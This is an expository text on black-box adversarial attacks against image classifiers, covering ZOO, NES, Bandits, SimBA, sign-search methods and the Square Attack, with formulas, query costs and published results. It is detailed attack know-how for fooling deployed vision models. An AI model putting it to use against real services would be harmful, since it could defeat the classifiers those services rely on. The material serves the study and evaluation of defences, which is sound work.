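Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no distance limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the distance limit doesn't raise the success rate.

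Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in the original paper's results. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Defensive distillation had shown the same sign, since JSMA almost never worked directly but transferred examples did. These signs don't appear in every case, and Athalye and colleagues did not present them as a complete test. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still presents their three categories.

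Running C&W with its standard objective is a weak test of a defence that breaks gradients or adds a detector. The attack overcame defensive distillation because it happened to bypass the saturated softmax. It has no built-in way to handle a preprocessing step with zero gradient, and it doesn't optimise against a detector that its objective leaves out. High accuracy under such a test may only mean that the evaluator attacked the wrong function. Athalye and colleagues argue that every defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack has to change as well.

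They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first five of ten images and another succeeds on the last five. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the robust accuracy is 0% because no image survives both.

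## Estimating gradients from queries

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can estimate its gradients but not compute them directly. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, submits the image, and records how the scores change. Repeating this for every pixel value gives an estimate of the whole gradient, which the attacker can use to run C&W or PGD almost as they would with access to the model. The obstacle is the number of queries this takes, and later methods differ mainly in how they reduce it.

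### ZOO: C&W without the weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted C&W in this way. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses only a function's values and not its slopes. They kept the C&W objective, but its misclassification term needs logits, and many services return only probabilities. They therefore used the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} \log F(x')_i - \log F(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

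They present this as a new loss function, but in exact arithmetic it equals C&W's term, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities is the same as the difference between their logits.

To estimate the slope at pixel value $i$, ZOO submits two images, one with that value raised by a small amount $h$ and one with it lowered by $h$:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

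Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. In the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the margin is 1 and has slopes of 4 and 3. Raising the first pixel by 0.0001 gives a margin of 1.0004, and lowering it gives 0.9996. Dividing the difference of 0.0008 by 0.0002 gives the correct slope of 4. Two more queries give the slope of 3 for the second pixel.

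One extra query, on the unaltered image, also gives the curvature at every pixel value already measured. Chen and colleagues used the curvature in a version of their attack based on Newton's method, but the version based on Adam was faster and found smaller perturbations in all four of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments.

#### The cost of a full gradient

Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier in several of these experiments, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each image has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is about an hour and a half. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from a single backward pass.

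Carlini and Wagner used 200,000 gradient steps per attack when they compared objectives. With estimated gradients on Inception v3, that many steps would take about $10^{11}$ queries, or 34 years at the same speed. ZOO avoids most of these queries in three ways.

**Random coordinates.** ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values and picks again. Each slope still takes two queries, but the attack makes its first update after 256 queries instead of the 536,406 needed for a full gradient.

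ZOO can reduce the search space by looking for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it to the size of the image by interpolation. This leaves 3,072 values, so a full gradient would take 6,144 queries. This works only if some coarse, smooth perturbation fools the network. That may not be true for difficult images, so ZOO can move to a grid of 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 when progress stalls.

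On the larger grids, ZOO uses importance sampling. It divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and picks pixels more often from regions where the perturbation is already large. These regions tend to be near the main object, while the corners and edges usually matter less.

#### Results

The table compares ZOO's Adam version with white-box C&W. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean $L_2$ distance.

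| Images and goal | C&W | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 1.50 |
| MNIST, chosen class | 100%, 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 100%, 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 100%, 0.37 | 88.9%, 1.20 |

On the small images, hiding the weights gave almost no protection against an attacker with unlimited queries. Chen and colleagues report iterations instead of queries. Each iteration used 256 queries, so their iteration limits allowed 768,000 queries on MNIST and 256,000 on CIFAR-10 for each value of $c$. They tried up to nine values, so one attack could use as many as 6.9 million queries on MNIST.

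On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues limited each attack to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, fewer than one full gradient would take. They also fixed $c$ at 10, because searching for it would have taken too much computation. ZOO's perturbations were about three times as long as C&W's there, though Chen and colleagues still found the resulting images visually indistinguishable from the originals.

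The ZOO paper reports a targeted ImageNet attack on only one image, a bagel chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. ZOO made Inception v3 label it "grand piano" after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement of the grid, the attack failed within its limit of 20,000 iterations, and without importance sampling it took 17,403 iterations to succeed. Because the test used a single image chosen for its difficulty, it is weak evidence of how much each technique helps in general.

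### NES: random directions

ZOO changes one pixel value per pair of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all of them at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method of optimising without gradients. It draws random noise vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, adds and subtracts each one at a small scale $\sigma$, and weights each vector by the resulting difference in the score $P$:

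$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i)\right) u_i$$

In the two-pixel example, the margin has a slope of 7 along the direction (1, 1) and a slope of 1 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (7, 7) and (1, −1), which average to the true gradient, (4, 3).

The estimate is very rough when it uses far fewer directions than there are pixels. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient, in 25 opposite pairs. For an image of 268,203 values, the expected cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The attack can still work because the errors point in different directions at each step and tend to cancel, while the small correct part adds up.

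Here, each pair of queries measures the slope of the score along one random direction that involves the whole image. The method assumes that the score is fairly smooth at the scale of the noise, but it assumes nothing about the gradient's structure.

Ilyas and colleagues fed these estimates to PGD and attacked Inception v3 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The attack reached a randomly chosen target class on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They describe it as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation methods such as ZOO, but they made no direct comparison because ZOO minimises the $L_2$ distance while their attack works within an $L_\infty$ limit. Changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 26, compared with 3.4 for ZOO's bagel image. Part of the reduction in queries therefore probably comes from NES having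 an easier task.

### Bandits: reusing what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, asked how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They gave a single-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. Since random signs are right half the time, about 60% of all signs were correct. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

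They also proved that NES gives nearly the same estimate as least squares, which is the best possible method when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any large improvement therefore had to come from prior knowledge, and they found two useful regularities:

- Successive gradients along an attack's path are similar, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES throws this information away by starting a new estimate at every step.
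- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Replacing the gradient with its average over square tiles keeps it pointing in roughly the same direction. Tiles of 10 by 10 pixels reduce the number of unknowns a hundredfold.

Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from a family of problems in which a player learns only the result of the action just taken. It keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at a time. If $u$ is a random direction, $\beta$ the size of the trial correction and $h$ the size of the probing step, the update is

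$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L(x + h(v+\beta u)) - L(x + h(v-\beta u))}{\beta h}\,u$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. If adding some of $u$ to the estimate leads to a higher loss than subtracting it, $v$ turns towards $u$. (The paper's formulas give this correction the opposite sign, which would turn the estimate away from the gradient.) The image then moves a step along $v$. To use the second regularity, the attack stores $v$ at low resolution, with one value per tile.

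Each pair of queries thus improves an existing estimate instead of adding to one that the attack soon discards. The attack also assumes that the gradient changes little between consecutive steps and between neighboring pixels.

Each regularity reduced both failures and queries in an experiment on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. NES failed on 22.2% of images, Bandits with only the running estimate on 11.6%, and Bandits with both the running estimate and tiles on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the mean number of queries was 1,735 for NES, 1,214 for Bandits with only the running estimate, and 703 with both.

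### SimBA: one direction at a time

The methods so far use queries to measure the slope, then take a separate step. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in an attack called SimBA, which works through a fixed set of directions in random order. For each direction $q$, it adds a step of length $\epsilon$ and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average, because the first attempt often works.

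On the two-pixel classifier, SimBA with steps of 0.2 first tries raising the first pixel. This increases the margin, so it lowers the pixel instead, and the margin falls from 1 to 0.2. Raising the second pixel also increases the margin, but lowering that pixel brings the margin to −0.4, so the network misclassifies the input. The attack takes four trials, plus one query for the starting score. The $L_2$ distance from the original input is 0.28, compared with a minimum of 0.2.

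SimBA uses each direction only once, and the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the perturbation after $T$ accepted steps has length exactly $\sqrt{T}\epsilon$. With a step size of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the length is 2 after 100 accepted steps and 4 after 400. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same length.

SimBA uses each query only to check whether a particular step helps, not to measure how steep the slope is. The method relies on the assumptions that stepping one way or the other along most directions helps, and that the attacker needn't choose directions carefully because the boundary is close. Guo and colleagues tested the first assumption on a ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Stepping one way or the other lowered the correct class's probability 73% of the time when the direction was a single pixel value, and 98% of the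 time when it was a low-frequency wave pattern across the image.

The wave patterns reduced the median number of queries for an untargeted attack on ImageNet from 944 to 582. But they excluded some perturbations that the attack needed. In targeted attacks, the pixel version succeeded on every image, while the wave version failed on a few percent of them. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the wave patterns did not reduce the number of queries.

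*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports an attempt to extract better directions from the gradients of other networks. These directions did about as well as the wave patterns, which suggests that a fixed list of directions can't reduce the number of queries much further. SimBA remains a common point of comparison, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a strong baseline.

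### Searching the corners of the L∞ limit

An $L_\infty$ limit lets each value change by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction, so the perturbation must lie within a cube. If the loss is roughly linear inside this cube, the best change raises every value with a positive slope by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every other value by $\varepsilon$, which puts the perturbation at a corner. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, found that the perturbations from white-box PGD on a CIFAR-10 network also lay mostly at corners.

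The attacker then needs only one choice per pixel value, plus or minus. An image with $n$ values has $2^n$ combinations of signs, too many to try, so the Parsimonious attack starts with large blocks and gives every value in a block the same sign. On ImageNet, it begins with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels in each colour channel, which makes 192 blocks. It measures how much switching each block from minus to plus would raise the loss, and first switches the blocks that would raise it most. It then checks whether switching any back would raise the loss further. If the network still isn't fooled, the attack splits each block into four and continues.

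Measuring the gain from switching one block takes one query. To avoid measuring every gain again after each switch, the attack assumes that a block's gain can only shrink as other blocks switch (diminishing returns). It can then use the old gains as upper limits and recheck only the block with the highest limit.

Moon and colleagues gave a two-pixel example in which this assumption fails. Switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is still at minus, but by 1.43 if the first has already switched. The classifier is linear, and the assumption fails because the cross-entropy loss is curved. If the loss were a difference of logits, the gain would be the same in both cases. For a real network, the assumption is an approximation whichever loss the attacker uses.

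The approximation worked well on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where the attack fooled the network on 48.0% of 1,000 images within 20,000 queries. Bandits succeeded on 38.6%, and a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps on 47.2%. The lead over PGD was only eight images, and more PGD steps or restarts might have reversed it. But the result shows that an attacker without gradients can match a standard white-box test.

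Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, also searched for signs, but by repeatedly dividing the image. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with random signs and flips all of them. It keeps the flip if the loss rises and undoes it otherwise. Then it does the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, and so on.

Suppose an image has eight values with equally steep slopes, and the starting guess has the right signs for the first four slopes and the wrong signs for the last four. Flipping all eight signs brings no gain, flipping only the first four makes the guess worse, and flipping only the last four makes every sign correct. This takes three flips, while testing the signs one by one would take eight.

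Each query therefore shows whether most of the signs in a block are wrong, with steeper slopes counting for more. The method assumes that the slopes' effects add up and that the slopes are similar in size, so that a few steep ones don't outweigh the rest. It doesn't assume that neighbouring pixels behave alike or that successive gradients are similar.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that a complete pass does at least as well as the white-box fast gradient sign method, if small changes in the loss reflect the true slopes. By their formula, however, a complete pass on an Inception v3 image can take up to 1,048,576 queries, about twice as many as ZOO needs for a full gradient. The attack is useful because it usually succeeds long before then. On an undefended MNIST network, it needed an average of 12 queries.

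### Flat and noisy scores

Finite differences measure the same slope that a white-box attacker computes, so gradient masking also affects them. If the score is flat around the image, both queries return the same number and the estimate is zero. With ten-level thermometer encoding, for example, moving a pixel value of 0.66 by 0.0001 in either direction does not change the network's output.

Defensive distillation causes a similar problem for ZOO. C&W overcame it by reading the logits directly, but ZOO has to recover their differences from probabilities. When the probabilities of all the wrong classes round to zero, their logarithms are minus infinity and the difference between two queries is undefined. ZOO's loss is equivalent to C&W's only while the returned probabilities are precise enough.

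Rounding can also make the estimated gradient zero when the network is undefended. Chen and colleagues found that C&W's tanh substitution made ZOO's estimated gradients vanish on MNIST, where many pixels are close to black or white. At $w = 5$, changing $w$ by 0.0001 changes the pixel value by about $9 \times 10^{-9}$. The gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so both queries may contain identical images. Chen and colleagues therefore used projection instead for MNIST.

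Noise in the scores instead produces large, meaningless slopes. Suppose each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The difference between two scores then has noise of about 0.0014, and dividing by $2h = 0.0002$ turns this into an error of about 7, larger than the true slope of 4 in the two-pixel example. Averaging 100 repeated measurements would reduce the error to 0.7 but require 100 times as many queries.

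A larger $h$ helps with both problems. With $h = 0.1$, the same noise causes an error of only 0.007, and the step is large enough to change the thermometer encoding. But the estimate then describes the average slope over a wider range, which may differ from the slope at the image. Ilyas and colleagues treat $h$ as a setting to tune in their work on Bandits, because smaller steps are more accurate in principle but less reliable in practice.

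SimBA and the corner searches depend less on the slope at a single point, because they compare scores after larger changes. A SimBA step of 0.2 on one pixel value crosses two thermometer levels, and switching a large block by $\varepsilon$ will push at least some of its pixels across a level. But these attacks also cannot tell which changes help if the score stays at exactly 1 for every change they try.

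### Training a substitute

A transfer attack takes its gradients from a substitute model instead of estimating the target's. In the method developed by Papernot and others, the attacker submits a set of images to the target and trains the substitute on the target's outputs. After this training, each attack needs queries only to test the result.

Chen and colleagues compared this approach with ZOO. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might not know, but started its training with only 150 images.

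| Images and goal | ZOO | C&W on a substitute | Time to train the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | 100% | 33.3% | 6.2 minutes |
| MNIST, chosen class | 98.9% | 26.7% | 6.2 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 100% | 25.3% | 7.8 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 96.8% | 5.3% | 7.8 minutes |

For a targeted MNIST attack, ZOO took 1.62 minutes and the substitute method took 0.80 minutes after training. Including training time, the substitute method becomes faster from the eighth image, although about three-quarters of its attacks fail. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues note in *Prior Convictions* that substitutes tend to need more queries overall, but compare better as the number of images to attack grows, because the attacker trains the substitute only once.

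Chen and colleagues considered the method impractical for Inception v3 because the substitute would have to be nearly as large as the target and would need a lot of training data. An attacker can instead use networks that others have already trained on ImageNet. The 2018 paper on NES cites such an attack on Clarifai, a commercial service. The attack needed no queries to prepare, but only 18% of its targeted examples succeeded.

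An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using a substitute's gradients to choose which directions to try on the target. If a direction doesn't transfer, the attacker can tell from the scores after a query or two and try another. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* reports that score-based attacks guided this way are extremely effective when the substitute was trained for the same task as the target.

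## How the Square Attack works

The Square Attack makes a random change to the image, submits the result to the model, and keeps the change only if the loss falls, so it never has to estimate a gradient. This method, called random search, goes back to a 1963 paper by Leonard Rastrigin, who drew each change in a random direction and gave it a fixed length. Andriushchenko and colleagues also kept only the changes that lowered the loss, but they chose changes that suit image classifiers and move the image almost as far from the original as the distance limit allows.

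### The loop

In an untargeted attack the loss is the margin, so the model makes an error once the loss is below zero. The attack takes an image $x$, its correct label, a limit $\varepsilon$ and a maximum number of queries, and runs as follows:

```
best = x plus a random starting pattern, clipped to the allowed range
query the model on best and record the loss

repeat until the model misclassifies best or the queries run out:
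    look up the current side length h in the schedule
    pick a random square of side h and a random change inside it
    candidate = best plus the change
    move candidate back within distance ε of x and within [0, 1]
    query the model on candidate
    if its loss is lower than the recorded loss:
        best = candidate, and record the new loss
```

Each pass through the loop takes one query. The attack stores only the best image so far and its loss, so the only information it gets from a rejected change is that the change didn't help.

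The Square Attack can undo an earlier change by drawing another square over it. SimBA can't do this because it uses each direction only once. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA adds only a small change at each step, while the Square Attack's perturbation is close to the limit from the first query.

### Stripes and squares for the L∞ limit

Like the earlier searches over corners, the $L_\infty$ version considers only perturbations whose values are $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and searches for a good pattern of signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful $L_\infty$ perturbations usually have this form, as they would if the loss were roughly linear within the limit.

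The Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each column of the image, it draws a random sign for each colour channel and shifts that channel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction along the whole column. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the signs (+, −, +), every pixel in the column gains 0.05 in red, loses 0.05 in green and gains 0.05 in blue. An image 224 pixels wide needs 672 random signs. The researchers chose stripes because they found convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, particularly sensitive to them.

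Each later change covers a square at a random position. For each colour channel, the attack draws either $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$, adds it to every value in the square, and clips the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the attack draws −0.1 for the red channel. A red value that was 0.05 above the original moves to 0.05 below it. A value that was already 0.05 below would move to 0.15 below, but clipping returns it to 0.05 below. Every red value in the square therefore ends up $\varepsilon$ below the original.

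In effect, each query tests one square painted in one of $2^3 = 8$ colours. Every value in the square ends up changed by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, except some close to black or white. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a value that was originally 0.98 can't go above 1, so it changes by either +0.02 or −0.05.

The earlier corner searches divided the image into a fixed grid of blocks, but the Square Attack can put its square anywhere. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a square of side 50 has 175 × 175 = 30,625 possible positions. The attack can therefore line up a square with whatever part of the image affects the network's output, even if that part would straddle several blocks of a grid.

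The code in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, has two small inefficiencies. It doesn't check whether the square already has the randomly chosen colour, so it sometimes uses a query on an image it has already scored. It also chooses positions from a range that is one too short, so the bottom row and rightmost column, which make up less than 1% of a 224×224-pixel image, keep their starting stripes throughout.

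### A run on the two-pixel classifier

The two-pixel classifier from the C&W section has a margin of $1 + 4\delta_1 + 3\delta_2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the four corners to search are $(\pm 0.15, \pm 0.15)$. The table shows a run that treats each pixel as a square of side 1 and starts at (+, +).

| Query | Signs tried | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +) | 2.05 | Starting point |
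| 2 | (−, +) | 0.85 | Kept |
| 3 | (+, +) | 2.05 | Rejected |
| 4 | (−, −) | −0.05 | Error found, attack stops |

The starting pattern raises the margin above 1, its value for the unaltered image. The second query flips the first pixel and lowers the margin by 1.2. The third flips it back, which needlessly retests the starting pattern because the attack doesn't record the patterns it has tried. The fourth flips the second pixel and takes the margin below zero.

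The smallest $L_\infty$ change that makes this classifier misclassify the input is about 0.143, so a limit of 0.15 is just enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.14$, even the best corner would leave a margin of 0.02, and the attack would use up all its queries without finding an error.

The published pseudocode has a slip. At the start, it records the loss of the unaltered image instead of the striped one. In the same example, suppose the second query had flipped the second pixel instead of the first. The margin would have fallen from 2.05 to 1.15, which improves on the striped image but is still above the unaltered image's margin of 1, so the pseudocode would reject the change. Torchattacks scores the striped image first and would keep the change.

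### The size of the squares

The side of the square shrinks during the attack. If $p$ is the share of the image that a square covers and $w$ is the image's width in pixels, the side is

$$h = \sqrt{p\,w^2}$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. The starting value of $p$ is the attack's only free setting. The schedule for 10,000 queries halves $p$ eight times. For a 224-pixel image and a starting value of 0.05, it gives these sizes:

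| Halvings so far | In force after query | Side | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 | 1,225 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 625 |
| 3 | 200 | 18 | 324 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 13 | 169 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 9 | 81 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 3 | 9 |

Early on, the signs are random, and a large square can change the margin a lot in one query. Once the attack has found a fairly good pattern, a large square overwrites many useful signs along with the harmful ones, so it rarely helps. Small squares can still correct details. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare shrinking the squares to reducing the step size in gradient descent.

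The schedule of square sizes scales with the query limit. At query 250, a run limited to 10,000 queries uses squares of side 18, while a run limited to 500 already uses squares of side 6. The first 500 queries of a long run therefore differ from a run limited to 500 queries, and the attacker has to choose the limit in advance.

Implementations also use different schedules. Torchattacks starts $p$ at 0.8 by default and adds a ninth halving at query 500, which brings the final square's side in the example down to 2. AutoAttack's version also starts at 0.8. It stops after 5,000 queries but halves $p$ at the points meant for 10,000, so it never reaches the last two sizes.

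#### Schedules learned from data

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the schedule by hand. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein tested how much a learned schedule could improve on it. They trained two small neural networks, one to choose the size of each square and one to choose its colour. Both networks base their choices on how much of the query limit the attack has used and how often recent changes have succeeded. Training required the gradients of one CIFAR-10 model, but the finished attack needs only scores.

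They ran it on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and compared it with whichever hand-made schedule did better, the original or AutoAttack's. The table shows how much further the learned version reduced robust accuracy.

| Query limit | Mean reduction | Range across the 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 points | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.6 points | 0.9 to 2.1 |
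| 5,000 | 0.4 points | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The hand-made schedules waste queries mainly at the start, and with 5,000 queries they do nearly as well as the learned ones. Most of the gain came from learning the square sizes. On one model with a limit of 500 queries, learned sizes reduced the accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9%, and adding learned colours made no further difference.

The learned attack shrank its squares more slowly when many changes were succeeding. A fixed schedule can't adapt this way because it shrinks the squares at the same points for every image. On the model used for the colour analysis, the learned attack also picked black and white about 18% of the time each, more often than the other six colours and above the 12.5% expected if all eight were equally likely. Black darkens all three colour channels together, and white brightens them.

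### Moving perturbation around for the L2 limit

The $L_2$ limit applies to the perturbation's total length. Once that length reaches $\varepsilon$, the attack can increase the change in one place only by reducing it somewhere else. The $L_2$ version therefore picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and strengthens it in the other enough to bring the total length back to $\varepsilon$.

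It also uses a different pattern. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that $L_2$ perturbations tend to be concentrated, with large changes to some pixels and only slight changes to many others. They imitate this with a pattern that has two peaks of opposite sign and fades towards the edges without reaching zero. For a window of side 5, their formula gives these values before scaling:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
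| 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.36 | 1.36 | −0.36 | −1.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The pattern's values come in three sizes because each step inward from the rim adds a term of the series 1, 1/4, 1/9, starting with the smallest. The values are 1/9 = 0.11 at the rim, 1/9 + 1/4 = 0.36 inside it, and 1/9 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.36 at the peaks. The attack turns the pattern on its side half of the time.

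The start covers the image with a 5 by 5 grid of these patterns, each with random signs, and scales the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$. Each later change works as follows:

1. Pick two windows of side $h$ at random, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The sizes follow the same kind of schedule as before, but never go below 3.
2. Scale the new pattern to length 1 and give it a random sign. Scale the existing perturbation in $W_1$ to length 1 as well, and add the two.
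3. Set the perturbation in $W_2$ to zero.
4. Put the combined pattern in $W_1$, scaled to use all the length that is now available.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 4 for each colour channel. If $\nu$ is the current perturbation and $c$ is the number of channels, the length available in channel $i$ is

$$\sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1 \cup W_2,\,i}\|_2^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2 - \|\nu\|_2^2}{c}}$$

The first term is the amount of perturbation already in the two windows. The second is the channel's share of any allowance left unused because pixel values were clipped at black or white.

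If the perturbation to a greyscale image has length 0.6 in window $W_1$ and 0.8 in a non-overlapping window $W_2$, the new perturbation in $W_1$ has length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. The squared length in the two windows together is 1 before and after, so the total length stays at $\varepsilon = 5$. If clipping had reduced the total length to 4.9, another $25 - 24.01 = 0.99$ of squared length would be available, and the new length in $W_1$ would be $\sqrt{1.99} = 1.41$.

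Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the perturbation has length exactly $\varepsilon$ after such a change. Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 can shorten it, but the next change can restore the lost length. As in the $L_\infty$ version, the attack submits the image and keeps the change only if the loss falls.

### A different loss for targeted attacks

The margin suits untargeted attacks because it compares the correct class with its closest rival. In a targeted attack, the target has to overtake every other class, which on ImageNet means 999 of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore use the cross-entropy of the target class $t$:

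$$-Z(x')_t + \log \sum_k e^{Z(x')_k}$$

Suppose the target class has a logit of 1 and two other classes are tied for the highest logit at 6. A change lowers one of these two to 5 and leaves the other logits the same. The target still trails the leading class by 5, so a loss based on that gap doesn't fall, and the attack discards the change. Lowering the leading classes would reduce this loss only if both fell in the same query. The cross-entropy loss falls from 5.70 to 5.32, so an attack that uses it keeps the change and can lower the other class later.

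Cross-entropy can work in the Square Attack even though it produced longer perturbations than the logit difference in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. C&W minimizes the perturbation's length, and lowering the scores of irrelevant classes lengthens it. The Square Attack's perturbation is already about as large as the limit allows, so lowering those scores doesn't lengthen it. Cross-entropy also keeps falling past the decision boundary, but this doesn't affect the Square Attack, which has stopped by then.

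C&W follows the slope of its loss, so the steepness of the loss relative to the distance term matters, while the Square Attack's random search only checks which of two loss values is lower. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the target and the other class. This rises whenever $g$ rises, so both losses would lead the Square Attack to accept and reject the same changes, apart from rounding errors. The choice between them matters only when there are three or more classes.

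By default, however, Torchattacks uses the gap between logits as its loss for targeted attacks unless the user selects cross-entropy. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller square, using $p = 0.01$ instead of 0.05, which makes the first square 22 pixels wide.

### Why squares?

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by looking at the first layer of a convolutional network. At every position in the image, a filter in this layer multiplies a small patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels, by the same set of weights and adds up the results. A change to the whole patch can affect the sum through all nine weights, whereas a change to one pixel can affect it through only one.

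An attacker who can change a given number of pixels would therefore like to cover as many whole patches as possible. A rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels contains $(a - s + 1)(b - s + 1)$ patches of side $s$. For 36 pixels and patches of side 3, the count depends on the shape:

| Shape | Whole patches covered |
|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 16 |
| 4 × 9 | 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 10 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 |

Pixels scattered at random would rarely completely cover any of the patches that a convolutional filter processes. "Square Attack: a query-efficient black-box adversarial attack via random search" proves that, for a given number of pixels, a square covers the most patches of any shape made of rectangles. When the number of pixels isn't a square number, the best shape is the one nearest to a square.

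This argument shows only how much a change could affect a filter, and the actual effect can be smaller. Take a filter that detects vertical edges, with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each of its three rows. If every pixel in a patch changes by up to 0.1, the filter's output can change by up to 0.6. But the Square Attack changes all the pixels of a square in the same direction, and a uniform change of 0.1 to the whole patch leaves the output unchanged because the weights add up to zero. The output changes only where the patch crosses the left or right side of the square. If the square covers only the patch's right-hand column, the output changes by 0.3.

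Covering whole patches therefore can't explain why the attack gives every pixel in a square the same sign. Independent signs would, at least sometimes, match such a filter's weights better. The argument also deals only with the first layer, and it doesn't show that a larger change there lowers the margin.

#### The ablation

A more direct test is to remove parts of the design and count the queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for $L_\infty$ attacks on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. All the versions in the table start from vertical stripes.

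| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent for every value | 401 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | Independent for every value | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 |

The final design needs less than a fifth as many queries as the first version. Grouping the pixels into a square makes the biggest difference, reducing the mean number of queries from 401 to 153 with independent signs and from 339 to 73 with shared signs. Shared signs reduce the mean only slightly when the pixels are scattered, but roughly halve it for squares. Perhaps later layers respond to a uniform patch of colour, while scattered pixels largely cancel out regardless of their signs.

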